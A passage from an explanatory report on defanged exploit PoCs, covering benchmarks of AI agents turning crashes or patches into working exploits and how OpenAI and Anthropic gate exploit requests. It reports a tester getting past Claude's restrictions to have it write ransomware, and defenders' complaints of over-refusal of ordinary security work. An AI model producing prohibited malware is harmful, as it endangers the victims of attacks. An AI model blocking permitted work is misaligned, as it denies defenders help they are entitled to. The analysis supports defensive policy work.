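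Average times to attack are hard to interpret because companies measure them between different events. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines*, which includes a series for 2026, uses the date when evidence of an attack became public, which may be later than the attack itself. Tech Jacks Solutions says Qualys found an average of minus seven days for prominent flaws, in a study of one billion repair records at 10,000 organisations. It says the number is negative because attacks began before most organisations had finished patching, and in many cases before they had started. This differs from the time between disclosure and attack, and the second-hand summary is too unclear for the figure to be compared with older ones.

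The Qualys study also uses CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Because that list leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked, an author can't use an average from it to estimate how likely a new PoC is to lead to an attack. If attackers were already using a flaw before it became public, a PoC published later cannot have caused the first attack, though it may help others to join in. Academic data depend less on companies' lists but cover less. McDaniel and fellow researchers used a system set up to receive internet scanning to record two years of it, and could trace the history of 63 threats.

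The date of the first attack is also a poor guide to when a typical organisation will face one. In Kenna's later data, sensors recorded attacks on 17 percent of exploited flaws on the first day that they had a signature for the flaw. Less than 0.2 percent of all recorded attack activity fell on that first day, and most came over the following months. In the 2020 volume, attacks took about two and a half months after the patch to reach half of the organisations that would eventually see them, and about six months to reach 80 percent.

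Organisations patched somewhat faster than that at first, fixing half of their vulnerable systems in about a month, but they took about five months to fix 80 percent. An obstacle that kept every attacker out for the first month after a patch would leave them roughly half as many systems to attack. The obstacles around ProxyLogon lasted about a week. That helps organisations already installing the patch, but on Kenna's figures most systems would still be vulnerable when the week ended.

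## How well AI models supply the missing parts

Someone who lacks the skill to restore a defanged PoC may be able to get that skill from an AI model. Researchers have tested models by giving them part of what an attack needs, such as a crash, a patch or a written description, and measuring how much of the rest they produce. In most of these tests the model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands, look at the results and try again.

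None of the tests used deliberately defanged PoCs. But a model given only an input that crashes a program is in much the same position as someone reading a trigger-only PoC, and a model given only a patch is like someone who has found no public code.

### From a crash to control of the program

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 898 tasks, all based on real flaws. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 concern V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript), and 193 concern the Linux kernel.

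For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. In the museum example, it would get the name of several hundred characters that causes the crash and have to work out the rest of the exploit. The agent has two hours to run unauthorized code, and it proves that it has done so by fetching a secret that only such code can reach. Another AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

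In the main experiment, the researchers switched off standard defences such as ASLR. They then switched the defences on and repeated only the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Solved with defences off (of 898) | Solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 15 | 0 |
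| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 4 | 0 |

The best model, which Anthropic had not released to the public, turned about 17 percent of the crashes into exploits when there were no defences and 5 percent when there were. In the spring of 2026, models still usually could not do the work that a trigger-only PoC leaves out.

The drop between the two columns is also relevant to exploits published with a step missing. Capsule8 and watchTowr both withheld an ASLR bypass, and most of the exploits in this test stopped working once the models had to get past such defences themselves, with GPT-5.5 losing more than four fifths of its successes.

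The low percentages partly reflect the choice of flaws, since nobody has shown that all 898 are exploitable and some tasks may be impossible. Together, the models solved 239 tasks, counting some longer runs. The two best models had different strengths, with 56 tasks solved only by Mythos Preview and 26 only by GPT-5.5. Time also mattered, as GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 percent. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving more, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early because they had concluded that the flaw was not exploitable.

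The main count also leaves out exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview fetched the secret in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 fetched it in 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. The flaw they used was often a more powerful one near the intended one. An attacker would count these exploits as successes. An author who withholds everything after the crash can still lead an agent to the right part of the program.

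In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line input that crashed a developers' build but produced only a harmless error message on the released version. The agent still developed the input into an exploit, though the exploit failed once the researchers restored the defences.

Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, although the academic authors designed the test. The companies switched off their deployment safeguards for most of the experiments, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. Only one judge, a Claude model, checked the Mythos Preview results. In a sample of 58 exploits that people had also checked, it accepted two that used the wrong flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

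### V8 with its defences on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested whether AI models could write a full exploit of V8 with all its usual defences on. These include a "heap sandbox", which Google added to confine an attacker who has corrupted part of the engine's memory. The test covers 41 flaws reported in 2024 or later.

The agent receives the source code, a short description and the patch, but no triggering input. It has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. The researchers ran every model three times on each flaw and combined the results.

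This test checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running an attacker's instructions, so it shows where a model gets stuck. Most tests record only success or failure. For six of the nine models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost of a run |
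|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when the researchers used OpenAI's command-line program instead of their own. No other public model managed this on any flaw.

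Several public models could produce a trigger-only PoC for half or more of the flaws but could not supply the rest of the exploit. Mythos Preview, by contrast, completed 18 of the 21 exploits that got past the sandbox. The weaker models often stopped with many turns left, so running out of turns does not explain the difference. Lee and Brumley took the gap as a forecast of what public models would soon be able to do.

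People may also misjudge which missing parts are too hard to restore. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an exploit using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Someone who withholds a step because few people could work it out may likewise overestimate how much protection this gives.

The percentages from the two tests are not comparable. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder, yet Mythos Preview exploited 44 percent of the flaws in ExploitBench and only 21 percent of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym, where the defences were off. The model had three attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench and one in ExploitGym. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, which often includes a test that triggers part of the fault. ExploitGym includes many crashes that automated testing found, and these tend to be less useful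 to an attacker than flaws that people report.

### Scores since May 2026

Both tests came out because older ones had become too easy. Anthropic found no public exploit test difficult enough for Mythos Preview when it announced the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that much of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did not show up in the earlier tests.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work. This training was not always an advantage in writing exploits. The specialized model did better on ExploitGym, but the general model did better on ExploitBench within the usual 300 turns. The gap on ExploitBench narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

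Anthropic says it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for such tasks and that any skill probably comes from general improvement. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model came close to Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym but fell behind when the time limit rose from two hours to six. SecurityWeek reports that on another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trailed it considerably at exploiting them. Estimates of how well a model restores exploits can therefore depend on the test and on how long the model may work.

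In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The test, published four months earlier, could therefore no longer measure further improvement. OpenAI also says that Astra uses far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Astra scored much lower elsewhere. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, gives 39.0 percent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym score is more than double the best result in May. However, in August OpenAI was running both tests on its own versions of the software, so some of the increase may come from a different set-up.

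### From a PoC to a working exploit

Readers often start with more than a crash, such as code that shows the attack but does not run, or that fits a different target. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar case as part of a larger study of website penetration testing. A model had to write an exploit that achieved a specified effect on a test site, given the site's address and details of a weakness, including a sample PoC.

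The nine models are old by now and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. On average, 69 percent of their exploits ran without a syntax error, but only 26 percent worked. Qwen-Max did best, with 44 percent of its exploits working.

Nearly half of the failed exploits lacked values that the attack needed. One flaw required twelve parameters, for example, and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third of the failures, the model had changed or dropped unusual characters in the PoC, which accidentally defanged the code because the attack depended on them. The researchers think the models "corrected" these characters as if they were mistakes.

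The same tendency could help a reader whose PoC contains real mistakes. In a separate task, Yang and colleagues gave the models 36 exploits with syntax errors and the resulting error messages, and allowed up to five rounds of repair. The models fixed about 60 percent of the exploits.

Planted errors that produce an error message are likely to offer little protection. The errors in Nguyen Jang's ProxyLogon code were of this kind. A subtler error might let the program run to the end but do the wrong thing. The repair task did not test for such errors, because it passed an exploit as soon as it ran.

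### From a patch to a crash

An author who delays a PoC until users have patched assumes that attackers cannot quickly make their own from the patch. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Patch-to-PoC* on 100 Linux kernel flaws. All came from a Google programme that pays for kernel exploits, so the flaws were already known to be exploitable. An AI agent received the patch and the unpatched kernel's source code and had to write a program that crashed that kernel, without internet access.

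The better of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, succeeded on 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run. An average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4. When the researchers retried the failed cases, the total rose to 64 and then levelled off.

Flaws that depend on the exact timing of two operations were harder. The model reproduced 29 percent of those and 64 percent of the rest. It also mattered how much the kernel's developers had written about the patch:

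- If their note explained how to trigger the flaw, the model succeeded in 6 of 8 cases.
- If the note admitted a problem but gave no instructions, it succeeded in 44 of 79.
- If the note did not mention a problem at all, it succeeded in 6 of 13.

The first and last groups are too small to compare precisely, but keeping quiet about the flaw did not stop the model. This gives some support to Errata Security's doubts about disguising patches.

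For such flaws, delaying a trigger-only PoC may withhold something that a model can produce in twenty minutes. But agents in ExploitGym that already had a triggering input gained control in at most 22 of 193 kernel tasks, even without the defences. The two studies used different models and partly different flaws, so their figures cannot be treated as successive steps of one process. Pu and colleagues ran the kernel with a debugging feature that reports memory errors immediately, so some of their crashes might pass unnoticed on an ordinary machine.

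### From a public description

A model has the least to work with when only a written description of the flaw is public. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 100 flaws in open-source web applications. They first gave the models only the description, then added information step by step. The table shows how often each model produced a valid PoC.

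| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| Description and patch | 13 percent | 20 percent |
| The same, with the files that the patch changed | 21 percent | 34 percent |
| The same, with relevant functions from elsewhere in the program | 38 percent | 54 percent |
| The same, with examples, step-by-step reasoning and feedback on failed attempts | 68 percent | 72 percent |

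The 8 percent figure is more serious than it looks next to the kernel results, because a valid PoC for a web flaw may be close to a finished attack. Triggering the flaw may be enough to do the harm, as in FIRST's example of the disclosed password.

The later rows matter more to an attacker today. The researchers trace 86 percent of the failures to missing context, such as how the program's files fit together, which anyone can look up if the program is open source. They had to collect this context for the models by hand, but current agents can search the files themselves. The low figure for a description alone therefore mostly reflects what two older models could do without tools. Publishing only a description may still protect closed-source products somewhat better, because the attacker cannot simply read the code.

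### Replacing a payload

None of these studies measured whether a model can replace a payload that opens a calculator with a harmful one, which is far easier than anything they did measure. A successful exploit in ExploitGym or ExploitBench is itself a PoC with a harmless payload. In ExploitGym it fetches a secret from a practice machine, and in ExploitBench it changes a label that the operating system attaches to the running program. The agents that produced these exploits had already done the work needed to get from a PoC that only causes a crash to one that can open a calculator.

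The work that remains after that is mostly ordinary programming, which models do well and which the Sundown kit's operators managed without AI. A model that cannot turn a crash into an exploit may still easily delete a kill switch or change a target address in source code, so a low score in these tests is no evidence that the simpler kinds of defanging are hard to undo.

However, a criminal may want more than a simple payload. Lee and Brumley point out that a weaponized exploit may also have to avoid security software and keep access to the machine. They did not test either ability.

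### Cost and human help

Part of an exploit's restoration cost is now the price of running a model. The averages per attempt look low, but an attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If one divides the whole cost of a test by the number of flaws solved, the prices come out roughly as follows:

- A kernel crash from a patch cost about $7 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
- A working exploit from a triggering input, without defences, cost about $260 with GPT-5.5.
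- A full V8 exploit with the defences on cost about $1,400 with Mythos Preview, counting three runs on each of the 41 flaws.

Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of those V8 flaws, far more than even the most expensive result cost. The cost of the results excludes the labor of preparing the tests. Zhao and colleagues spent more than 600 hours building copies of the vulnerable applications and over 120 checking the PoCs. An attacker would need only one such copy, but someone without technical skill might struggle to set it up.

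In most of the tests the agent works alone, so the results apply more to unskilled users than to experts. A few correct decisions from a skilled person can greatly improve the results. In a small comparison in PentestEval, security experts working with a tool called PentestGPT completed 39 percent of their attacks on the practice sites, against 31 percent when an agent took their place. Another automated system also completed 31 percent on its own, but 67 percent when the researchers gave it the experts' choice of which weakness to attack next.

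Wang and colleagues add that a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that an agent left incomplete. They score such an exploit as a failure, although it might save the attacker days of work.

Simple encouragement does not replace expertise. Lee and Brumley set up automatic reminders for the models to submit their work or keep going. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the V8 sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

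### Known answers in the training data

In all five studies, all or nearly all of the flaws were already public, and other people had published exploits or explanations for many of them. A model may therefore be recalling answers from its training data. Pu and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on flaws patched before and after their models' training data ended. The better model reproduced 59 percent of the earlier flaws and 52 percent of the later ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 100 flaws, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

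ExploitBench guards against direct copying by changing the memory layout each time it checks an exploit. Agents submitted 429 programs with fixed memory addresses, and none of these programs earned credit. Changing the layout makes copied addresses useless, but agents can still use methods they remember. Lee and Brumley saw agents use general techniques from their training, much as a human expert would, and do not claim to have ruled out memorization.

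If noze's figures are right, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original flaws and 39 percent on recent ones. It may have memorized some of the older answers, or the recent flaws may be harder. Scores for other models on both sets would help distinguish between these explanations.

For an old flaw, it makes no practical difference to the victim whether the model reproduced the missing step from its training data or worked it out. The difference matters to an author publishing a new PoC, because no model has been trained on that flaw. The score on recent flaws is therefore the better guide to what a model might restore in the first weeks, when most systems are still unpatched.

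### Practice machines and real targets

An agent in these tests works against a known version of the program, usually has the source code, and has no limit on attempts. In ExploitGym it can also reset the target after a crash. An attacker cannot reset a real server this way and may not know its version or settings. Lee and Brumley required an exploit to work in three consecutive rounds, but always on the same build of V8, so the result does not show that it would work on other versions. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it managed to exploit.

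The V8 tests also don't cover a full attack on a victim's computer. They run the engine by itself, but in Chrome it runs inside another sandbox that an attacker would have to escape too.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular used real software and hardware and planted no flaws for the model to find. Some tasks require exploiting a known flaw in a realistic configuration, and others may require discovering a new one. Astra solved 63 percent of the tasks Irregular rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any task at the highest level, "Elite". Since finding a flaw may be part of the task, these scores probably understate how well Astra would do if given a PoC.

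OpenAI also reports that its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 itself, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape the heap sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which released a fix. This is the company's own account of work by experts with a restricted model. But the model could not have reproduced a published exploit from memory, because nobody had yet described the flaws, and it had no PoC to start from.

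## How AI developers handle requests for exploit code

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models did best in the tests of exploit writing, have both published how they handle requests for exploit code. Both companies mostly decide whether a user may have an exploit at all, and they give far more to people whose identity and work they have checked than to the public. Neither presents defanging as its main safeguard. OpenAI comes closest with a training method that rewards a model for answering part of a dangerous question while leaving out the details someone would need to act on the answer.

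### Safe completions

Developers used to train models mainly to refuse dangerous requests outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. In its example, OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, so a user who was refused could have got the details by rewording the question.

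OpenAI's newer method judges the answer instead of the user's apparent purpose. The model first learns from examples to choose one of three responses:

- It answers in full if the request is harmless.
- It gives a "safe completion", meaning general guidance without operational detail, if OpenAI's policy restricts the subject but does not rule it out.
- It refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives if it cannot safely meet even part of the request.

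The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards answers that score well. The score r is the product of two grades between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s):

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks for an exploit for the museum's badge program, and each response's score is its helpfulness grade multiplied by its safety grade. With invented grades, a complete exploit might earn 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it scores 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an explanation of the flaw and how to fix it might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An exploit with one step removed could be more helpful than the explanation, at 0.8, but if its safety is borderline, at 0.5, it scores only 0.4. The model would learn to explain the flaw because that response scores highest.

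The safety grade depends on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. This is close to asking how much work it would take to make a defanged exploit harmful again. An exploit that opens the calculator would probably fail, because its code for breaking in already works. A written account of the flaw without code or memory addresses might pass. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

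Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had another AI model grade the answers. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training. On prompts with an unclear purpose, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's. The experimental model with the new training also did better than the other one on these prompts. The experimental comparison is better evidence for the method, because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways.

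The researchers then had reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The reviewers could call two answers equally helpful.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Answers rated more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model trained to refuse | 87 percent | 30 percent |
| Experimental model trained on safe completions | 90 percent | 53 percent |
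| o3 | 85 percent | 32 percent |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90 percent | 56 percent |

Unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. However, the experimental model with the new training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illicit activity. The researchers think most of these extra failures were minor.

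These results are weak evidence about exploit code in particular, because the main figures group cybersecurity with other illicit behaviour. The graders also judged each answer by itself, and nobody tried to fill in what the model had left out. The tests therefore show that the answers contained fewer dangerous details, but not how long the omissions would delay someone.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

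By August 2026, OpenAI had made access to advanced security help depend on who was asking. Its Daybreak program gives approved defenders one of two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate screening system that checks ordinary users' requests. Daybreak Red offers specialized security models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal declarations from them, and monitors how they use the models.

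OpenAI compared the levels by measuring how often its models completed requests such as those for exploit chains, login bypasses and ways to gain administrator privileges.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0 percent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3 percent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0 percent |

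Removing the screening system raised the rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals in this test. The test covers only the most sensitive requests. Blue is still useful for other work, and OpenAI recommends it for finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches.

The figures come from OpenAI's own test and measure whether a model responds, not whether its code works. OpenAI does not explain how it counted partial answers. In one published example, a user asked for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while the other three set-ups began by saying they could not provide the code. The published extracts stop there, but a safe completion may have followed, so the low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol could include some answers that left out the dangerous part.

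Later models have kept the same division. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a new security model on November 5, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), only a limited number of Red customers received it at first. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, testing only the systems they have permission to test. This resembles a PoC with a fixed target, except that the limit applies to what the model does as an agent. If a person copies an exploit the model wrote, the training does not limit where they run it.

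### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which is for approved organisations. The two differ in their safeguards, chiefly safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When it redeployed Fable 5 after a dispute in June 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use to sort requests.

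| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, destroying data, hiding from security software | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, escaping from a virtual machine | Blocked until Anthropic can better restrict access to users it knows |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Often allowed, but the classifiers still block a large fraction |
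| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Allowed, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report or a patch. It accepts that professionals need the same code and says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. Its lists make no exception for an exploit with a harmless payload or a missing step.

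The payload can still change a request's category. Asking for an exploit that installs ransomware would be prohibited use, while asking for one that opens the calculator would presumably be high-risk dual use. Fable 5 blocks both categories, so requesting a harmless payload doesn't help an ordinary user get an exploit.

Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but wants to let it find the ones those models could also find, because defenders then have a chance to fix them. The lists make no such exception for exploits that other models could write.

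### The safety margin and the weaker model

A classifier will block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones, so its developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic chooses to block some requests that are probably harmless so that it can catch more of the dangerous ones that resemble them, and it calls this the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

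A wide safety margin particularly affects defanged code. An exploit for a test machine looks much like one for a victim's machine, and a classifier may have only a few lines of the conversation to tell them apart, so a wide margin blocks both.

Fable can pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at launch that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, and security professionals would encounter the safeguards much more often.

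The hand-over relies on the weaker model, Opus 4.8, lacking skill. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. This is plausible for the hardest steps, since the slightly older Opus 4.7 solved almost none of the ExploitGym tasks. For easy changes, such as a new payload or target address, the hand-over can protect people only if Opus 4.8 also refuses. Opus 4.8 does have its own cyber safeguards, which Anthropic used to relax for approved users.

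Anthropic has since narrowed the margin without allowing exploits:

- Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the new safeguards block 60 percent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because of this change.
- Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9, still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing. In early testing it made about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says that the safeguards remain as robust as before.

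Anthropic's figures for the two reductions measure different things. The Fable 5.1 figure counts only harmless requests, while the Fable 5.2 figure counts all cybersecurity blocks.

### Who can get an exploit from Claude

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, describes the company's general models as blocking most cyber work. People who need more can apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail:

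- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users, and requires background checks and evidence of the team's security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but says that high demand is causing delays.
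- Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Up to 25 users per organisation can have it, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

Independent researchers publish many PoCs, as Nguyen Jang did for ProxyLogon, but these researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Whether Defense Access covers a PoC may depend on how much the PoC does. A PoC that only crashes the program to confirm a flaw could count as checking a vulnerability, while a full exploit that opens the calculator looks more like exploit development. Anthropic does not say where it draws the line. If full exploits are excluded, an individual could get at most a PoC that triggers the flaw.

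For approved teams, the main limit on requests is what the payload does. Red Team Access allows an exploit that gains control of a machine, but every tier prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### Irregular's five dimensions

The security company Irregular has proposed a way for developers to judge each request by what the code would do for an attacker and for a defender. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) object to rules that depend on the topic or on what users say about themselves. They found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its introductory words.

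Their framework rates the technical content of a request on five dimensions and ignores the user's stated purpose:

- **Offensive Action Contribution** is how much of an attack the answer would complete. Raters consider the amount of work left, not just the number of steps.
- **Offensive Risk** is the harm that the attack could do, including how far it could spread and whether anyone could reverse the damage.
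- **Technical Complexity** is the level of expertise in the answer, from that of a non-expert to that of someone with ten or more years' experience.
- **Defensive Benefit** is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users** is how often defenders make such requests.

These ratings can distinguish between similar requests. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make a program run automatically, one whenever a Cisco network device starts and the other whenever someone logs in to Windows. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same class, but the experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common among legitimate users, because Windows administrators routinely set up such programs.

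The framework rates requests and leaves each developer to set a policy on which ones to refuse. The strictest example policy in the paper allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate.

### Three limits under the framework

Linder and colleagues do not rate defanged exploits. The ratings below apply their definitions to the museum example as an illustration, and other raters might disagree.

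Suppose someone asks a model for an exploit that gets past ASLR on a museum's computer and encrypts every file on the network. The model's contribution is "Meaningful", because it does the main technical work but the user still has to carry out the attack. The risk is "Medium", since the museum could lose its records and take months to recover. The complexity is "Practitioner", the level of someone with roughly three to ten years' experience. The defensive benefit is "Negligible", and legitimate requests like this are "Extremely rare".

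The table shows what happens if the user asks for the same exploit with one limit added.

| Limit | What changes | What stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| It opens the calculator instead of encrypting files | Defensive Benefit rises to "Moderate" and Expected Frequency to "Occasional" | Contribution, Risk, Complexity |
| It attacks only a lab machine, whose address is a setting | Nothing changes much | All five |
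| It attacks only a lab machine, because its memory addresses fit no other | Contribution falls somewhat, and Risk may fall to "Low" | Complexity, Benefit, Frequency |
| The step that gets past ASLR is missing | Contribution falls to "Minimal" and Complexity to "Apprentice" | Risk, Benefit, Frequency |

The calculator raises the defensive ratings because a tester can now use the exploit to check a patch. The risk stays at "Medium" because the rater has to assume the user intends harm and consider what the exploit could become. A more lenient rater might average over all plausible uses and give a lower rating.

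Writing an exploit for a lab target changes the ratings only if the exploit depends on that machine's memory layout. An attacker would then have to do extra work for each new victim, which reduces the code's contribution. The risk may also fall because the attack spreads less easily.

Leaving out the ASLR bypass lowers the contribution most, because the bypass is the hardest part of the work. It does not change the risk, which is the harm a finished attack would do. If someone else publishes a working bypass, the contribution goes back up to "Meaningful", even though the model's answer has not changed.

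Under the strictest policy, no single limit in the table is enough for the model to comply. A payload that only opens the calculator leaves the risk too high, and restricting the exploit to a lab target leaves the benefit too low. The model could accept a request with both limits if the target is hard to change. It would still refuse a calculator exploit without the ASLR bypass, even though supplying a missing step often takes an attacker far more work than changing a fixed target. To give credit for missing steps, a developer would need a policy that also considers contribution, as two other examples in the paper do.

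The framework rates each request separately, which is a particular weakness when an exploit is made harmless by leaving out a step. A user could obtain the incomplete exploit in one conversation and ask for the missing bypass in another. Linder and colleagues recommend additional controls that assess requests together. They also mention partial answers as a possible extension and refer to OpenAI's work on them, but have not yet developed the idea.

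In 2024, Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* suggested an approach similar to delayed release, in which a model might refuse to write exploits for newly published flaws but help with older ones that most systems should already have patched. The post also lists responses between allowing and refusing a request, such as answering while monitoring the user or only after an identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted both measures.

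### Complaints from defenders

Defenders complain about refusals of much more than exploit code. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, who had registered the domain in one of the altered copies of WannaCry, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", according to SC Media, which reported both complaints.

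Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledged that even researchers with approved access to GPT-5.5-Cyber had complained of persistent refusals, and it presented GPT-5.6-Cyber's higher completion rate as its answer.

One tester's experience suggests that safeguards can be too strict and too loose for the same person. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for patterns in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. A safeguard blocked the request, and he applied to the verification program. A few days later, Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but told him he still could not do things like write ransomware. He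 then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware.

Helton concluded that the remaining limit was more of a suggestion than a firm control. This is one person's account from April 2026, before Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three, and he does not report whether the ransomware worked. But it shows a risk of relying on identity checks. Once a developer relaxes the safeguards for an approved user, they may let through a prohibited payload along with the legitimate work.

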